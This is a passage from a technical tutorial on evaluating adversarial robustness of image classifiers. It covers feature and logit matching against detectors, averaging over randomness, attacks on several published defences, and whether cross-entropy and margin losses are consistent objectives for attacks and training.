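A sum of a classifier term and a detector term is hard to optimise because the attacker has to balance the two. Feature matching replaces both with one distance. The attacker picks an ordinary photograph of another class, called the guide, and alters the cat photograph until the network's internal numbers for it resemble those for the guide. The method comes from Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*. If φ(x) is the list of numbers, or features, that a chosen layer of the network outputs for image x, and x_g is the guide, the attack minimises

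$$\|\phi(x') - \phi(x_g)\|^2$$

over all images x′ within epsilon of the original. Neither the label nor the detector appears in this formula. The attack on class centres in the previous section has the same form, with a fixed centre in place of a guide's features.

A perfect match would still satisfy both requirements. If φ(x′) equals φ(x_g), any function of these features has the same output for both images. The layers after the chosen one compute such a function, so the network gives the altered cat the guide's label. A detector that uses the same features also computes one, so it accepts the altered cat if it accepts the guide. The attacker can check in advance that the guide has the right label and passes the detector. The attacker has no weight to tune and doesn't need the detector's gradient.

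In practice, the features match only approximately. If h changes by at most L for each unit of distance between features, its values for the altered image and the guide differ by at most L times the remaining distance. A close match is therefore usually good enough, unless the detector is very sensitive.

The argument covers only what the system computes from φ(x′), so it doesn't cover a detector that examines the pixels or an earlier layer, or one that runs the network again on noisy copies. The natural layer to match is therefore the last one before the label and detector computations separate.

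Sabour and colleagues studied how networks represent images, so their experiments had no detector. They used Caffenet, an image classifier, and let each colour value change by up to 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. They matched the outputs of its layer FC7, which produces 4,096 numbers just before the class scores. For 100 random pairs of photographs, Caffenet never gave the altered image its original label, and in 95% of cases it gave the guide's label. On the other networks they tried, that figure was 97% to 100%.

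The altered images also had ordinary-looking features. In 71 of another 100 pairs, the altered image and its guide had the same three nearest neighbours among the features of other images in the guide's class. Images from an attack designed only to cause a wrong label were usually not close to their nearest neighbours. Matched images should therefore be much harder to catch with a detector based on unusual features.

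### A detector that adds noise

*The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) proposes detecting adversarial images by how their logits change when random noise is added. The idea is that noise partly undoes an adversarial change and pushes the logits back towards the true class.

Suppose the network labels an altered cat photograph as a dog. The lead is the dog logit minus the cat logit. The detector measures it once on the image as submitted and again on many noisy copies, then computes

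$$\text{statistic} = \text{lead without noise} - \text{average lead with noise}$$

It does the same for every class other than dog, and rejects the image if any of the results is above a threshold. (The detector also standardises each result using ordinary images, which doesn't affect the argument.)

Tramèr and colleagues treated the two parts of the statistic separately. The first is high if the network is unusually confident in its label. The second, with its minus sign, is high if noise often changes the label. These invented numbers, with a threshold of 2, show how different attacks affect them:

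| Image that the network labels "dog" | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dog photograph | 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Altered cat, ordinary PGD | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| Altered cat, smallest-change attack | 0.1 | −4 | 4.1 |
| Altered cat, PGD averaged over noise | 40 | 35 | 5 |
| Altered cat, matched to the ordinary dog | 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 |

PGD keeps raising its loss after the label has changed, so the classifier becomes far more confident than it is on an ordinary photograph. An attack that seeks the smallest change leaves it with too little confidence, because the image ends up just across the decision boundary, where noise easily brings back the cat label. Averaging PGD's loss over noisy copies makes the wrong label more stable but still rewards excess confidence. For an image to pass, its dog label needs to be about as confident and stable as that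 of an ordinary dog photograph.

On CIFAR-10 with epsilon at 8/255, Roth and colleagues detected 99.1% of ordinary PGD attacks while rejecting 0.2% of unaltered images. They then designed an attack against their own defence, which averaged the loss over 100 noisy copies of the image at each step. The detector still caught 71.4% of those attacks, with 4.5% false alarms. They also tried following the gradient of the detector's statistic, which worked less well.

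Tramèr and colleagues matched logits instead. They recorded the logits of one ordinary image from each class, then used PGD to minimise the squared distance between the altered image's logits and those recorded for a wrong class. This always fooled the classifier. The detector caught 17% of the attacks when it used one type of noise and 10% when it combined ten. The ten-noise version needs looser thresholds to keep the same false alarm rate, which probably explains why it caught fewer.

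Matching the logits controls only the lead without noise, because the detector computes the lead with noise from other inputs. The attack worked as well as it did because the two leads are related. In a logistic regression model, for example, confidence depends on the distance to the decision boundary, which also determines how much noise the label can withstand. The relation is looser in a deep network, so the detector still caught some images.

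### Averaging gradients over randomness

To deal with the remaining 17%, the attack had to take the noise into account. The standard tool for any defence with a random step is expectation over transformation (EOT), which also strengthened the attack on ME-Net. If L_r(x) is the attack's loss when the random draw is r, the attacker wants an image that does well on average over r. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from n independent draws:

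$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r[L_r(x)] = \mathbb{E}_r[\nabla_x L_r(x)] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L_{r_i}(x)$$

A single draw can point the search in a poor direction. Averaging n draws reduces the random error by a factor of the square root of n, so going from 10 draws to 100 cuts it by a factor of about three but takes ten times as much computation.

Tramèr and colleagues added a version of the matching objective averaged over the noisy copies, whose logits also had to resemble those of the ordinary image. The attack still fooled the classifier every time, and the detector flagged none of the altered images, a lower rate than for ordinary photographs.

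The attack by Roth and colleagues also used EOT, with 100 draws per step, so a lack of averaging can't explain its failure. The loss it averaged rewarded excess confidence, and more draws would have improved the gradient estimate without correcting that objective.

Averaging the squared distance, instead of averaging the logits first, also pushes the attack to make the label more stable. Suppose the guide's lead is 6, and noise moves the altered image's lead to 2 half of the time and 10 the other half. The average lead is 6, so a loss computed from the averaged logits would be zero. The squared distance is 16 in both cases, so the attack still has a loss to reduce.

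Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) independently made the same comparison in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, attacking the detector with 50 steps of PGD at the same epsilon. They replaced the single guide with the average logits of many ordinary images from the target class, averaging clean and noisy images separately. The table gives the share of attacks that the detector caught at a 5% false-alarm rate. The noise sizes are for pixels on a scale from −1 to 1.

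| Noise size | Margin loss | Margin loss, averaged over noise | Logit matching, including noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 55.4% | 51.8% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 48.8% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 98.4% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 98.6% | 88.2% | 0.0% |

Averaging alone left about half or more of the attacks detectable. But the comparison somewhat disadvantages the margin loss, because Hosseini and colleagues set it to keep increasing the target class's lead until it reached 50. This encourages the excess confidence that the detector checks for, and a smaller value might have worked better.

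They also showed that matched logits differ from ordinary ones by training a small neural network to recognise matched images from their clean and noisy logits. It caught 62.7% of them at a 5% false-alarm rate. One likely reason is that they matched class averages, while the logits of real photographs vary around the average. To evade this detector, they had to add a term for it to the objective, which cut detection to 1.7%. Training the detector against the new attack for another 25 rounds raised detection only to 2.9%. So matching can remove the need for a detector term against one detector, but the attacker may need the term again once the defender trains on matched images.

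### A generative classifier with four score terms

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, built a much more complex defence. An ordinary classifier computes a label from an image. A generative classifier estimates how probable the image would be under each label, then picks the label that fits best. In the version that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, the code does this for each class:

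1. An encoder network takes the image and the class, and outputs the mean and spread of a distribution over short codes.
2. The system draws ten codes at random from this distribution.
3. One decoder network rebuilds the input from each code, and another predicts the label.
4. The system scores each code by adding four terms: the negative error of the rebuilt input, the negative cross-entropy between the predicted label and the class, the log-probability of the code under a fixed distribution, and minus its log-probability under the encoder's distribution.
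5. The class's logit is the logarithm of the average of the ten exponentiated scores.

For CIFAR-10, the classifier takes as input features from VGG16, an ordinary image network. A detector then compares the final class probabilities with the average for ordinary images with the same label. It rejects the image if the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, is too high.

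Li and colleagues had tested attacks that combined a label term with a weighted detector term. The results below are for MNIST with epsilon at 0.2 and a different detector, which rejects images that are too improbable under their predicted label. The last column follows from the other two.

| Weight on the detector term | Accuracy left | Share of wrong labels detected | Images that beat both parts |
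|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.5% | 90.7% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 44.6% | 69.9% | 17% |
| 1 | 71.2% | 22.4% | 22% |
| 10 | 90.5% | 11.5% | 8% |

They took this trade-off as evidence that an attacker could not beat the classifier and the detector together. But the table only shows that no weight they tried made this sum work well. With the best weight, the attack beat both the classifier and the detector on 22% of the images.

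Tramèr and colleagues began with simpler tests, using an epsilon of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Random changes to the images, repeated a few thousand times, brought MNIST accuracy below 50%. This worked because scores based on ten random codes were very unstable. Even an unaltered image had a 5% to 10% chance of getting a wrong label each time the classifier ran, so an attacker could resubmit the same image until the classifier made a mistake. Drawing more codes would fix this but make the classifier slower.

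They then looked for adversarial examples that would succeed more reliably. The label's cross-entropy was the only score term that varied much between classes. An ordinary PGD attack on this term alone brought accuracy below 5% on both data sets. They drew 100 codes instead of ten during the attack, another use of EOT, and tested the results on the original classifier with ten. The detector caught only 20% of these attacks on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10, although the attack's objective did not include the detector.

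They first tried to remove the remaining detections by minimising the KL divergence directly. This failed, and it was slow because they had to compute the scores for every class. They then matched the label decoder's outputs to those for an ordinary image of another class. On CIFAR-10, this fooled both the classifier and the detector at once 99% of the time.

A simpler attack did better, succeeding every time. The CIFAR-10 classifier receives only the VGG features, so Tramèr and colleagues matched those to the guide's and ignored everything after them. The attack needed no averaging over the random codes, because they come after the VGG features, so an image with the guide's features has the guide's distribution of outcomes. In the defence by Roth and colleagues, the noise comes before the features, so the attack had to account for it.

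On CIFAR-10, most of the attack's success came from choosing the right score term. Without feature matching, the attack caused the model to misclassify at least 95% of inputs and evaded detection about 90% of the time, for a combined success rate of roughly 85%. Adding feature matching raised the combined rate by about 15 points, to roughly 100%.

On MNIST, the altered images had a 90% chance of succeeding each time the classifier ran. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the remaining failures came from the classifier's own randomness, since it also mislabelled ordinary images about 10% of the time. To check, they fixed the random seed, which made the classifier deterministic without changing its accuracy. They then reached 100% without matching features, by running PGD on the cross-entropy term and stopping as soon as the current image also passed the detector. This result supports their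 explanation, but it doesn't show that an attack can reach 100% on the original random classifier, a question they left open.

### Where matching fails

An attack succeeds if the classifier mislabels the input and the detector accepts it. Matching is a much stricter objective, since every logit or feature has to resemble the guide's. When epsilon is too small for a close match, the search can use up the allowed change on logits or features that don't affect whether the attack succeeds.

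Suppose the guide's logits are 0 for cat, 6 for dog and 0 for frog, and the attacker can produce only two images:

| | Cat | Dog | Frog | Label | Squared distance to the guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 3 | 2.9 | 0 | cat | 18.6 |
| Image B | 2 | 2.5 | −4 | dog | 32.3 |

The classifier mislabels only B, but A's features are closer to the guide's, so feature matching selects A. An attack on the margin would select B. Even a perfect search would make this mistake, so the feature-matching objective is not consistent. A distance of zero would still guarantee success if the guide itself passes the success test.

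The label and the noise statistic both depend only on differences between logits, so raising every logit by 5 changes neither. The attacker can therefore match these differences instead of the logits themselves, which removes one unnecessary requirement. Trying several guides also helps, since some will be easier to match than others.

The choice of layer matters too. Sabour and colleagues measured how much of the original feature distance between the two photographs remained after matching on Caffenet:

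| Largest change per colour value, out of 255 | Early layer (Conv2) | Late layer (FC7) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 79% | 32% |
| 10 | 66% | 12% |
| 15 | 57% | 7% |
| 20 | 50% | 6% |
| 25 | 45% | 5% |

At a limit of 10, the attack closed most of the distance at the late layer but only a third at the early one. A detector that uses an early layer is therefore harder to evade by matching features. The attack also has to take many steps. When Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with its linear approximation around the original image, at least 80% of the distance always remained.

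Matching sometimes failed, depending on the images and the network. With LeNet, a small network, it worked for some MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, but others needed changes so large that traces of the guide became visible. Sabour and colleagues also tried a Caffenet retrained to recognise photographic styles. Its class scores were easy to match, but attempts to match FC7 often stopped far from the guide. They suggest that retraining had distorted FC7, so distances in that layer no longer meant much. If matching stalls at one layer, an attacker should therefore try another, starting with the logits.

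Adversarially trained networks are a more serious obstacle. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) altered images to match a target image's features, taken just before the class scores, on normally and adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks. Small changes consistently brought the features close to the target's on the normally trained networks, but the adversarially trained ones required changes far larger than those allowed in training. With no limit on the change, the altered image came to look like the target image. A close match on an adversarially trained network may therefore require changes that the threat model forbids.

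Simpler attacks still cause many errors on adversarially trained networks, even when feature matching fails. Engstrom and colleagues measured distances between features, not how often the network misclassified images. An image can cross the decision boundary long before its features match those of another input, so a failed match is weak evidence of robustness.

Tramèr and colleagues expected their logit-matching attack to fail against the noise detector combined with an adversarially trained classifier. They left open how well that combination would work, and suggested putting the confidence part of the statistic directly into the objective. Such an attack would optimize for a wrong label with ordinary confidence that persists when noise is added, without constraining any other features.

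## Checking that the substitute still tracks misclassification

An attack objective can fail in two ways. It may be hard to optimise, as cross-entropy is when a confident model's gradients vanish, or its maximum may be at an image the classifier gets right. More steps, more restarts and a better optimiser can help with the first problem but not the second, where they may even make the attack less likely to succeed by bringing the search closer to that maximum.

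An objective with a misplaced maximum is not consistent, and even the "all-powerful optimizer" that Tramèr and colleagues imagine could fail with it. Nobody has such an optimiser, but a tester can check an objective on paper:

1. Write down the success criterion in terms of the system's outputs, such as logits and detector scores.
2. Treat those outputs as free numbers, without asking which ones the network can produce.
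3. Look for a failure whose objective is at least as high as that of a success.

A single pair in which a failure scores at least as high as a success is enough to reject the objective, because the threat model might leave the attacker with only those two outputs to choose from. If there is no such pair, every success scores higher than every failure, so the highest-scoring available output is a success whenever one is possible. The margin loss passes this test on an ordinary classifier. Feature matching fails it because an attack can succeed without matching the features.

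An objective that fails the test may or may not mislead the search on a particular network, depending on which outputs the allowed images can produce.

### How cross-entropy ranks inputs wrongly

Suppose the attacker can alter the cat photograph in two ways, which give these probabilities:

| | Cat | Dog | Frog | Label | Cross-entropy | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | cat | 0.92 | −0.29 |
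| Image B | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.00 | dog | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Only B is an adversarial example, but A has the higher cross-entropy. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of cat, which is lower in A. The label depends on whether some other class has more probability than cat. In A, dog and frog share the probability that cat has lost, and neither gets enough to win. The margin loss ranks the two images correctly. (It follows from the probabilities because the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.)

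A simple classifier with one input value shows what this does to a search. The attacker may change the input by any δ from −1 to 1, and the logit differences are

$$z_{\text{dog}} - z_{\text{cat}} = -0.05 - 0.25\,\delta \qquad\qquad z_{\text{frog}} - z_{\text{cat}} = -2.15 + 1.85\,\delta$$

| | δ = −1 | δ = 0 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog minus cat | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.30 |
| Frog minus cat | −4.00 | −2.15 | −0.30 |
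| Cross-entropy | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Margin loss | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.30 |
| Label | dog | cat | cat |

The two ends of the range have almost the same probabilities as images B and A. Every δ below −0.2 is an adversarial example, but a perfect optimiser of cross-entropy returns δ = 1, where the label is still cat. PGD does not always find this maximum, so it sometimes succeeds. Cross-entropy is lowest near δ = 0.05, so a run that starts below that point moves left and succeeds, while one that starts above it moves right and fails. With the margin loss, PGD moves left and succeeds from every start below δ = 1.

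In the same example, a tester who uses restarts could have one run end at −1 and another at 1. Code that keeps the image with the highest cross-entropy would then discard the successful one, so it should choose between runs by the success criterion.

The mistake can be far larger when there are many classes. Robey and colleagues give an example that works for any number of classes K. In one output, every class has a probability of about 1/K, with the true class slightly ahead. In the other, the true class and one wrong class each have a probability of about one half, with the wrong class slightly ahead. With 1,000 classes and the leading class 0.0001 above an even split, the cross-entropy is 6.81 for the correctly classified image and 0.69 for the adversarial example.

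Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, work out exactly where this confusion can occur. If the label is correct, the true class has the highest of K probabilities that add up to 1, so its probability p_y is more than 1/K. If the label is wrong, some other class has at least as much probability as the true one, so p_y is at most 1/2. Taking minus the logarithm gives

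$$\text{correct label} \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{CE} < \ln K \qquad\qquad \text{wrong label} \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{CE} \geq \ln 2$$

A value below ln 2, or 0.69, therefore guarantees a correct label, and a value of ln K or more guarantees a wrong one. Anything in between is ambiguous. This range can't be any narrower, because wrong labels can occur at values arbitrarily close to ln 2 and correct labels at values arbitrarily close to ln K. With two classes the limits are equal, so no value is ambiguous. The upper limit is 1.10 for three classes, 2.30 for ten and 6.91 for a thousand.

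These limits help to interpret a failed attack. Suppose the search ends with a cross-entropy of 0.5 on a photograph that does have an adversarial example. That example has a cross-entropy of at least 0.69, so the search stopped short of the maximum, and the choice of objective did not cause the failure. Cross-entropy's ranking can cause a failure only if the search ends in the ambiguous range.

Neither the margin loss nor DLR has an ambiguous range, because the sign of each changes exactly where the predicted label does, regardless of the remaining classes' scores.

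### A defence with one detector per class

The margin loss is consistent only for systems that pick the class with the highest logit and never reject an input. An instructive case is *asymmetrical adversarial training*, a 2020 defence by Yin and colleagues. Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to withstand their attacks, because its design was simple and its original evaluation included a well-motivated adaptive attack.

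Yin and colleagues train a separate detector for each class. The cat detector learns to give ordinary cat photographs a high score, and to give photographs of other classes a low score even after an attacker has altered them. They use the detectors in two ways:

- The integrated version has an ordinary classifier choose the label. If it chooses dog, the dog detector checks the image, and the system rejects the image if the score is below a threshold.
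- The generative version has no separate classifier. The label is the class whose detector gives the highest score, and the system rejects the image if even that score is below the threshold.

Against the generative version, Yin and colleagues maximised the highest score from any wrong class's detector:

$$L(x', y) = \max_{i \neq y} h_i(x')$$

Here h_i is the score from the detector for class i. A high score for dog or frog sounds like progress, but the formula leaves out the cat detector. In this invented case, the threshold is 0 and the attacker can produce images A and B:

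| | Cat | Dog | Frog | Result | Original objective | Dog minus highest other score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photograph | 4 | 1 | −2 | cat | 1 | −3 |
| Image A | 7 | 4 | 1 | cat | 4 | −3 |
| Image B | 1 | 2 | −2 | dog | 2 | 1 |

Image A raises every score by 3, so the objective goes from 1 to 4 but the label doesn't change. Image B is misclassified but has an objective of only 2, so a perfect optimiser would return A. Tramèr and colleagues point out that this can happen even with no limit on the change to the image.

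The attack on the integrated version had a related fault. It used the margin loss until the classifier's label was wrong, then switched to the same formula for the detectors. Suppose the classifier now outputs dog, the dog detector gives −2 and the frog detector gives −1. The search raises the frog score because it is the higher of the two. Even if the frog score reached 5, the system would still reject the image, because it checks only the dog detector's score.

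One possible repair is to raise the score of whichever class the classifier currently outputs. Tramèr and colleagues decided against it, because if the label switches from dog to frog during the search, all the work on the dog detector is wasted. They fixed a target class t in advance instead. For the generative version, their attack begins by maximising the target's lead over the other detectors:

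$$L_t = h_t(x') - \max_{j \neq t} h_j(x')$$

Once this lead reaches a small value κ, which keeps the label from flipping back easily, the attack switches to maximising h_t alone, so that the system accepts the image. The integrated version uses the classifier's logits in L_t and the target's detector afterwards. They ran 100 steps of PGD for each wrong class, with these results on CIFAR-10 at epsilon 8/255 and a threshold that rejects 5% of ordinary images:

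| Version | Robust accuracy, original attack | Robust accuracy, targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated | 30% | 11% |
| Generative | 55% | 37% |

The generative version is therefore less robust than a network with standard adversarial training. But the new attack also ran separately for each class, and no experiment in the paper measures how much the extra runs contributed. On other defences, splitting an attack by class has lowered accuracy by about one to twelve points. Doubling the steps to 200 and using 10 restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point, so the new figures are probably close to what this objective can achieve.

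Even the new objective fails the consistency test when read as a single number, because its value can drop at the switch from L_t to h_t. Suppose κ is 0.1 and the threshold is −2. An image whose dog score is 0.05 below its cat score is still labeled cat and has a value of −0.05. An image with a dog score of −1 and all other scores below −1.1 is a success, but has a lower value, −1. PGD still searches in the right direction because it follows the gradient and doesn't compare the two values. The drop matters only if the code uses the value to choose between finished images. Using the lower of L_t and (h_t − threshold) avoids the problem, since it is positive exactly when the system outputs the target and accepts the image.

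The defence's training has a similar gap. It pushes the wrong detectors' scores down on altered images but doesn't keep the right detector's score up. An altered cat image can therefore get a low score from every detector, and then even a modest score from the dog detector is enough for the image to be classified as a dog. Tramèr and colleagues suggest training every detector on altered images, but they didn't test this.

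### An inconsistent objective that worked

EMPIR is a defence that classifies each image by a majority vote of three networks. One uses full numerical precision, and the other two store their weights and activations in two to four bits. Tramèr and colleagues began with the simplest attack they could think of, which averages the three networks' probabilities and runs PGD on the cross-entropy of the average.

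They knew that this objective was inconsistent, because a majority needs only two networks and the average depends on all three. These invented probabilities of cat, with only cat and dog as classes, show the problem:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Majority vote | Average | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image C | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.99 | dog | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Image D | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | cat | 0.55 | 0.60 |

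Cross-entropy has no ambiguous range with two classes, so the fault comes entirely from the averaging. For a consistent objective, the attacker can compute each network's margin for a target class (the target's logit minus the highest other logit) and maximise the median of the three. This median is positive exactly when at least two networks predict the target class.

Tramèr and colleagues did not need it. Their simple attack cut accuracy to 1.5% with 100 steps and an epsilon of 0.031. The defence's designers had reported 13.5% accuracy against an attack with 40 steps and an epsilon of 0.1, which allows changes about three times as large.

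The attack probably worked because it could push all three networks well past the point where the disagreement matters. With ten classes, a network votes for cat only if it gives cat a probability of at least 1/10. If two networks do so, the average is at least 1/15, so at most one network can still vote for cat once the average falls below that. An objective that is stricter than necessary does little harm when epsilon is large enough for the attack to satisfy it.

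So it is reasonable to try an inconsistent objective first if it is simple. The adversarial examples it finds are still misclassified, so 1.5% is a valid upper bound on EMPIR's robust accuracy. But if the same attack had left accuracy at 40%, the images still classified correctly might have had no adversarial examples, or the search might have passed over images like C in favour of images like D. The tester would have needed to repeat the attack with a consistent objective before claiming that the defence was robust. Even then, a failed attack would be only moderate evidence of robustness, because a search can also miss the maximum of a consistent objective.

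### Robey's case against surrogate losses

Robey turns the problem with cross-entropy into a general argument in his thesis, which repeats and extends the paper he wrote with his colleagues. Standard adversarial training is a zero-sum game in which the attacker changes the images to raise the cross-entropy and the defender changes the network's weights to lower it.

Cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error, so it suits the defender but not the attacker. Robey therefore argues that the two need different objectives. He concludes that attacks that maximise cross-entropy are too weak, and that training on them prepares networks for the wrong images.

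His replacement for the attacker's objective is the highest logit difference over all wrong classes and all allowed images:

$$\max_{j \neq y}\; \max_{x' \in S}\; (z_j - z_y)$$

He proves that if this maximum is positive, the image that attains it is an adversarial example, and that otherwise none exists. The proof takes only a few lines because the difference is positive exactly when the label is wrong. His attack, Best Targeted Attack (BETA), runs a separate search for each wrong class and keeps the image with the largest difference. The defender then trains by minimising cross-entropy on that image. The attacker and defender now optimise different objectives, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

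BETA is close to the MultiTargeted attack of Gowal and colleagues. Robey notes that their theorem covers only linear functions, while his covers any classifier. However, their theorem shows that gradient steps reach the maximum, while his shows only that maximising the substitute objective also maximises the classification error. In a deep network the search can still get stuck before it reaches the maximum, so his claim that the attacker can now maximise the classification error directly with gradient methods is too strong.

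On nine of the strongest CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench, BETA with 30 steps and no restarts came within 0.17 points of AutoAttack. Auto-PGD with targeted DLR did slightly better with the same number of steps, so the result supports attacks on individual classes in general more than BETA in particular. These comparisons don't measure how well cross-entropy would have done on those models.

A separate experiment does include ordinary PGD, which uses cross-entropy. Robey trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 in several ways and attacked each at the checkpoint that did best on held-out images and again at the end of training. The table gives robust accuracy.

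| Training method | Best checkpoint: PGD, 40 steps | Best checkpoint: BETA, 10 steps | End of training: PGD, 40 steps | End of training: BETA, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 45.91% | 43.64% | 39.45% | 40.21% |
| TRADES | 47.76% | 44.31% | 42.92% | 40.97% |
| MART | 48.41% | 44.81% | 41.55% | 41.22% |
| BETA | 45.22% | 44.54% | 45.00% | 44.36% |

At the best checkpoints, BETA found more errors than PGD on every network, by 0.7 to 3.6 points. However, BETA takes 10 steps for each of nine wrong classes, more than twice as many in total as PGD. At the end of PGD training, the cross-entropy attack was slightly stronger than BETA.

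The networks trained with PGD, TRADES and MART lose several points of robust accuracy between their best checkpoint and the end of training, a problem known as robust overfitting. The network trained with BETA hardly changes. Robey attributes this to the corrected objective. He may be right, but BETA training also computes a candidate image for every class, so each training step takes far more computation, and he doesn't test the two changes separately. Stopping training early gets most of the benefit without the extra computation. At their best checkpoints, the networks trained with PGD and BETA have almost the same robust accuracy under Auto-PGD, 44.36% and 44.32%.

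### What cross-entropy has in its favour

Robey's criticism of cross-entropy is sound for attacks but goes too far for training. A wrong label implies a cross-entropy of at least ln 2, and this holds for every allowed image, so it holds for the worst one:

$$\max_{x' \in S} \big(\text{0-1 error at } x'\big) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{\ln 2}\, \max_{x' \in S} \mathrm{CE}(x', y)$$

If training brings a photograph's highest cross-entropy over all allowed changes below ln 2, none of those changes can make the classifier mislabel it. Standard adversarial training therefore minimises an upper bound on the worst-case error, if its search finds the true maximum. The classifier may label the image at that maximum correctly, but lowering the image's cross-entropy still lowers the bound. Results in another chapter of the thesis fit this view. Under a PGD attack on CIFAR-10, a network with ordinary training had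 1.25% accuracy, and one trained with PGD had 47.07%.

In attacks, the inconsistency often costs less than the theory allows. PGD checks the label along the way, so it can succeed on an image that it passes before reaching the maximum. Many attacks also push the cross-entropy beyond ln K, where the ranking no longer matters. Le and colleagues tested one ResNet-18 for each of three data sets, and their results suggest how large the cost might be:

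| Data set | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 58.39% | 57.61% | 55.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 33.55% | 28.85% | 27.68% |
| ImageNet | 29.36% | 27.34% | 25.26% |

AutoAttack found adversarial examples for another 3 to 6 of every 100 images. Inconsistency could account for all of these or almost none, since AutoAttack also makes many more runs and searches in other ways. A tester could find out by computing the cross-entropy of each adversarial example that only AutoAttack found. If it is lower than the failed search's final value, the objective ranked the two images wrongly, and if it is higher, the search stopped too soon.

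Cross-entropy is still worth including in a set of attacks, but it is a poor choice as the only objective used to support a claim of robustness, especially when there are many classes.

### Losses that rank inputs but not classifiers

Even the margin loss can mislead when its average is used to compare classifiers. Suppose one classifier labels all 100 test images correctly under attack, each with a margin loss of −0.01. Another labels 10 correctly, each with a margin loss of −10, and 90 incorrectly, each with a margin loss of 0.01. The average loss is −0.01 for the first classifier and about −0.99 for the second, so the second looks more robust even though it misclassifies 90 images.

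Le and colleagues prove that this problem is unavoidable. Ranking classifiers by their worst-case average loss is guaranteed to match ranking them by robust accuracy only if the loss is a positive multiple of the 0-1 error, plus a constant that may depend on the true class. This rules out every loss with a useful gradient. For cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR, they also prove that a classifier with almost 100% robust error can have a lower worst-case loss than one with no robust error.

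The proofs use artificial classifiers, but Le and colleagues found similar reversals in real ones. They compared a trained CIFAR-10 network with eight others. For each pair, they found an unaltered photograph that one network misclassified and the other classified correctly, even though the network that was wrong had the lower cross-entropy. The network that was right also correctly classified every altered version of the photograph that their search produced. They picked the photographs to show the effect, so we can't tell from these cases how common it is, but the cases are reason enough to compare defences by the number of errors instead of the average loss.

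### Consistency in the theory of training

Statisticians use the word "consistent" for a different property. An attack fixes the classifier and searches for an input with high loss, so the question is whether the classifier gets the highest-loss input wrong, whereas statisticians fix the data distribution and ask whether the classifier with the lowest loss makes few errors. A training loss is consistent for a distribution if any sequence of classifiers whose expected loss approaches its minimum also has an error rate that approaches its minimum. The loss is adversarially consistent if the same holds when the loss and the error are each replaced by their worst value within epsilon of each input.

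*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) sets out the main results for two classes, labelled +1 and −1. The classifier outputs a score f(x), whose sign gives the label. The loss is φ(y·f(x)), where φ is a continuous function that never increases and falls towards zero. In ordinary training, a convex φ is consistent for every distribution exactly when it has a negative slope at zero. Cross-entropy with two classes meets this condition.

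The adversarial case is stricter. A loss is adversarially consistent for every distribution exactly when some α satisfies

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\varphi(\alpha) + \varphi(-\alpha)\big) < \varphi(0)$$

If the two labels are equally likely for some input, the left side is the average loss for a score of α and the right side is the loss for a score of zero. The condition therefore requires that a score favoring one label can have a lower average loss than a score favoring neither. For a convex function, the average of the values at α and −α is never below the value at zero, their midpoint. So no convex loss is adversarially consistent for all distributions. Some non-convex losses are, such as a sigmoid curve shifted to one side.

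Two-class cross-entropy ranks inputs perfectly in an attack because it has no ambiguous range, but it fails the statistical test for adversarial training because it is convex.

The negative result relies on an unusual distribution, in which both classes are equally common and spread evenly over the same ball of radius epsilon. The lowest possible robust error is 50%, which a classifier achieves by giving every input the same label. A classifier that scores 1/n everywhere except at the centre, where it scores −1/n, has a robust error of 100%, because every input is within epsilon of both the centre and points away from it, so an attacker can always obtain the wrong label. As n grows, the scores shrink towards zero and the worst-case loss approaches φ(0), the lowest possible value for a convex loss on these data. Training can therefore bring the loss arbitrarily close to its minimum while the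 robust error stays at 100%.

Real data rarely look like this. For data whose distribution has a density, Frank proved earlier that common convex losses are adversarially consistent if and only if the classifier with the lowest robust error is unique, apart from regions where the choice of label doesn't affect that error. In the ball example, "always +1" and "always −1" are both optimal, but mixtures of the two are not, so the condition fails.

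Consistency guarantees only that the error eventually reaches its minimum, but Frank's 2025 paper also gives bounds on how quickly this happens. For adversarially consistent losses, the excess robust error (the amount above the minimum) is at most a constant times the excess worst-case loss. Convex losses satisfy a bound of the same form if, under the best possible attack on the data, neither label's probability is ever close to 50%. A weaker bound, which depends on the data distribution, applies in every other case where the loss is consistent.

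These bounds are for two classes and assume that the worst-case loss is computed exactly, whereas PGD training only estimates it from below. It is an open question whether the bounds are the best possible.

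## Finding out why an attack failed and reporting the result

When an attack leaves 50% robust accuracy, the tester still has to find out why it failed on those images. A log usually narrows down the possible causes. At every step, the attack should record the value of the objective and whether the image meets the success criterion. The tester can then ask these questions in order:

1. Is the gradient zero, or does computing it cause an error? If so, rounding or a component without a slope is blocking the search.
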